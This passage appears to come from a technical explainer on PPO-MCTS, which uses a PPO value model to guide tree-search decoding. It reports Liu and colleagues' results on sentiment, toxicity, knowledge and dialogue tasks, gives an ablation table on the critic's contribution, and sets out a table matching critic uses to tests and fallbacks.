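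Suppose the search has visited this prefix nine times, trying "bad" six times and "person" twice. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and their estimated values are −1 and 0.8. With $c = 8$, "bad" scores −1 + 8 × 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.71 and "person" scores 0.8 + 8 × 0.1 × 3/3 = 1.6, so the search explores "person" next. After a fixed number of repetitions, PPO-MCTS picks the next token according to how often the search visited each branch, then starts again from the longer text.

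New branches start with the critic's value for the prefix they extend, instead of the standard zero. A critic's values can all be far from zero, so starting at zero would make untried branches look far better or worse than explored ones. The change raised success in steering text towards positive sentiment from at most 79.7% to 86.7%.

Liu and colleagues tried four tasks. In sentiment control, the policy had to continue a negative text positively, or a positive text negatively, in at most 20 tokens. Search raised the success rate from 52.4% to 86.7% for positive text and from 65.3% to 91.1% for negative text. Human raters also judged that text produced with search had the desired sentiment more often than ordinary samples, but they found it on topic less often (37% versus 44% for positive text, and 30% versus 50% for negative).

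On a second task, search lowered measured toxicity by 34%. On a third, where the model wrote background knowledge to help another model answer questions, search raised the other model's accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.1%.

The fourth task is the most relevant to human preferences. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model on HH-RLHF, with a reward model and a critic of the same size. Search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753, and its win rate in a human comparison was 5 points higher than that of ordinary samples. A reward difference of 0.035 would normally mean a win rate of only 50.9%, or a lead of about 2 points. The rest of the lead may be chance or an improvement that the reward model didn't measure.

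### How much of the gain comes from the critic

Several other ways of choosing text help separate the critic's contribution from that of the search:

| Method | Positive sentiment | Average reward on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples from the PPO policy | 52.4% | 1.718 |
| Most probable token every time | 64.1% | – |
| Critic picks among 50 finished texts | 51.5% | – |
| Reward model picks among 50 finished texts | 72.2% | – |
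| Critic picks each token without search | 62.5% | 0.895 |
| Search with the reward model | 81.0% | 1.700 |
| Search with the critic | 86.7% | 1.753 |

The second row comes from a run of PPO-MCTS with only one branch, so the critic had no options to compare. The success rate still rose by 12 points, so part of the gain here came from making the text less random. The same concern applies to the dialogue result, where the search always took the most visited token but the baseline sampled at random from the more probable tokens. A fairer baseline would have always taken the policy's most probable token.

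Replacing the critic with the reward model kept 29 of the 34 points on positive sentiment. The reward model in that task was a sentiment classifier, which can often recognize the tone of an unfinished sentence. On dialogues, where a reward model's output for a fragment is less reliable, search with the reward model did slightly worse than no search. This is weak evidence that PPO had taught the critic something about unfinished responses to human prompts that the reward model lacked. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for them.

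The critic was useless for choosing among finished texts, probably because PPO never trains its output after the last token, where no reward remains. The reward model is better suited to this choice.

Letting the critic choose each token without search cut the dialogue reward almost in half, but that doesn't prove its values were bad. This method took the policy's most probable tokens and sampled among them using only the critic's values. If two tokens differ in value by 0.05, as is typical in a long response, the better one is only 5% more likely to be chosen. Even an exact critic would choose almost at random among the candidates and produce poor text. Search avoids this by also using the policy's probabilities and by looking several tokens ahead, where differences in value are larger.

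Search also favours branches that the critic overrates. If ten options are equally good and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-rated option is overrated by 0.15 on average. Averaging values over a branch reduces such errors, but not if the critic overrates everything that follows a certain phrase. A critic with a small average error can therefore still be unreliable for search.

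A different training target might also help. PPO's critic predicts the average score over possible completions, but scores for the best completion worked better in Rashid and colleagues' 2025 experiments with guided generation.

The main drawback of PPO-MCTS is that it is slow. With $S$ repetitions per token, it takes about $2S$ times as long as ordinary sampling, or 40 times as long for the dialogues, although reusing parts of the tree saves some of this time. More PPO training is an alternative to search. Training for ten times as many steps raised positive sentiment to 86.3% without search, but the text became less fluent. Combining search with five times as many training steps raised it to 96.2%.

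### Matching the critic to the use

For preference training, a sensible default is λ = 1 with either a group average or a critic. The group average is simpler if the developer has the compute to generate several responses per prompt. A critic is more useful when each prompt gets only one response, as long as it predicts the prompt's average score well. Uses that rely on differences between the critic's values for prefixes of the same response need stronger evidence.

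| Use | What the critic must get right | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing noise in training at λ = 1 | The average score for each prompt | On new responses, check that subtracting the prediction lowers the mean squared advantage | Average score of other responses to the prompt |
| Training with λ below 1 | Changes in value after different next tokens, including the end of the response | Check the average error by position, then compare changes in value with the rollout reference | λ = 1 |
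| Training without observed scores, as in DVPO | Differences between next tokens under the current policy | Repeat the rollout comparison as the policy changes | Bring back the observed score, or retrain the value model |
| Guiding a search | The ranking of continuations, including those the search selects | Score new continuations of the selected prefixes, and compare the final text with the policy's most probable text | Sample several finished responses and let the reward model choose |
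| Showing which parts of a response people valued | Changes in value, with a reward model that matches people's choices | Edit single spans and compare the critic, the rollout reference, the reward model and people's choices | Ask people about the spans directly |
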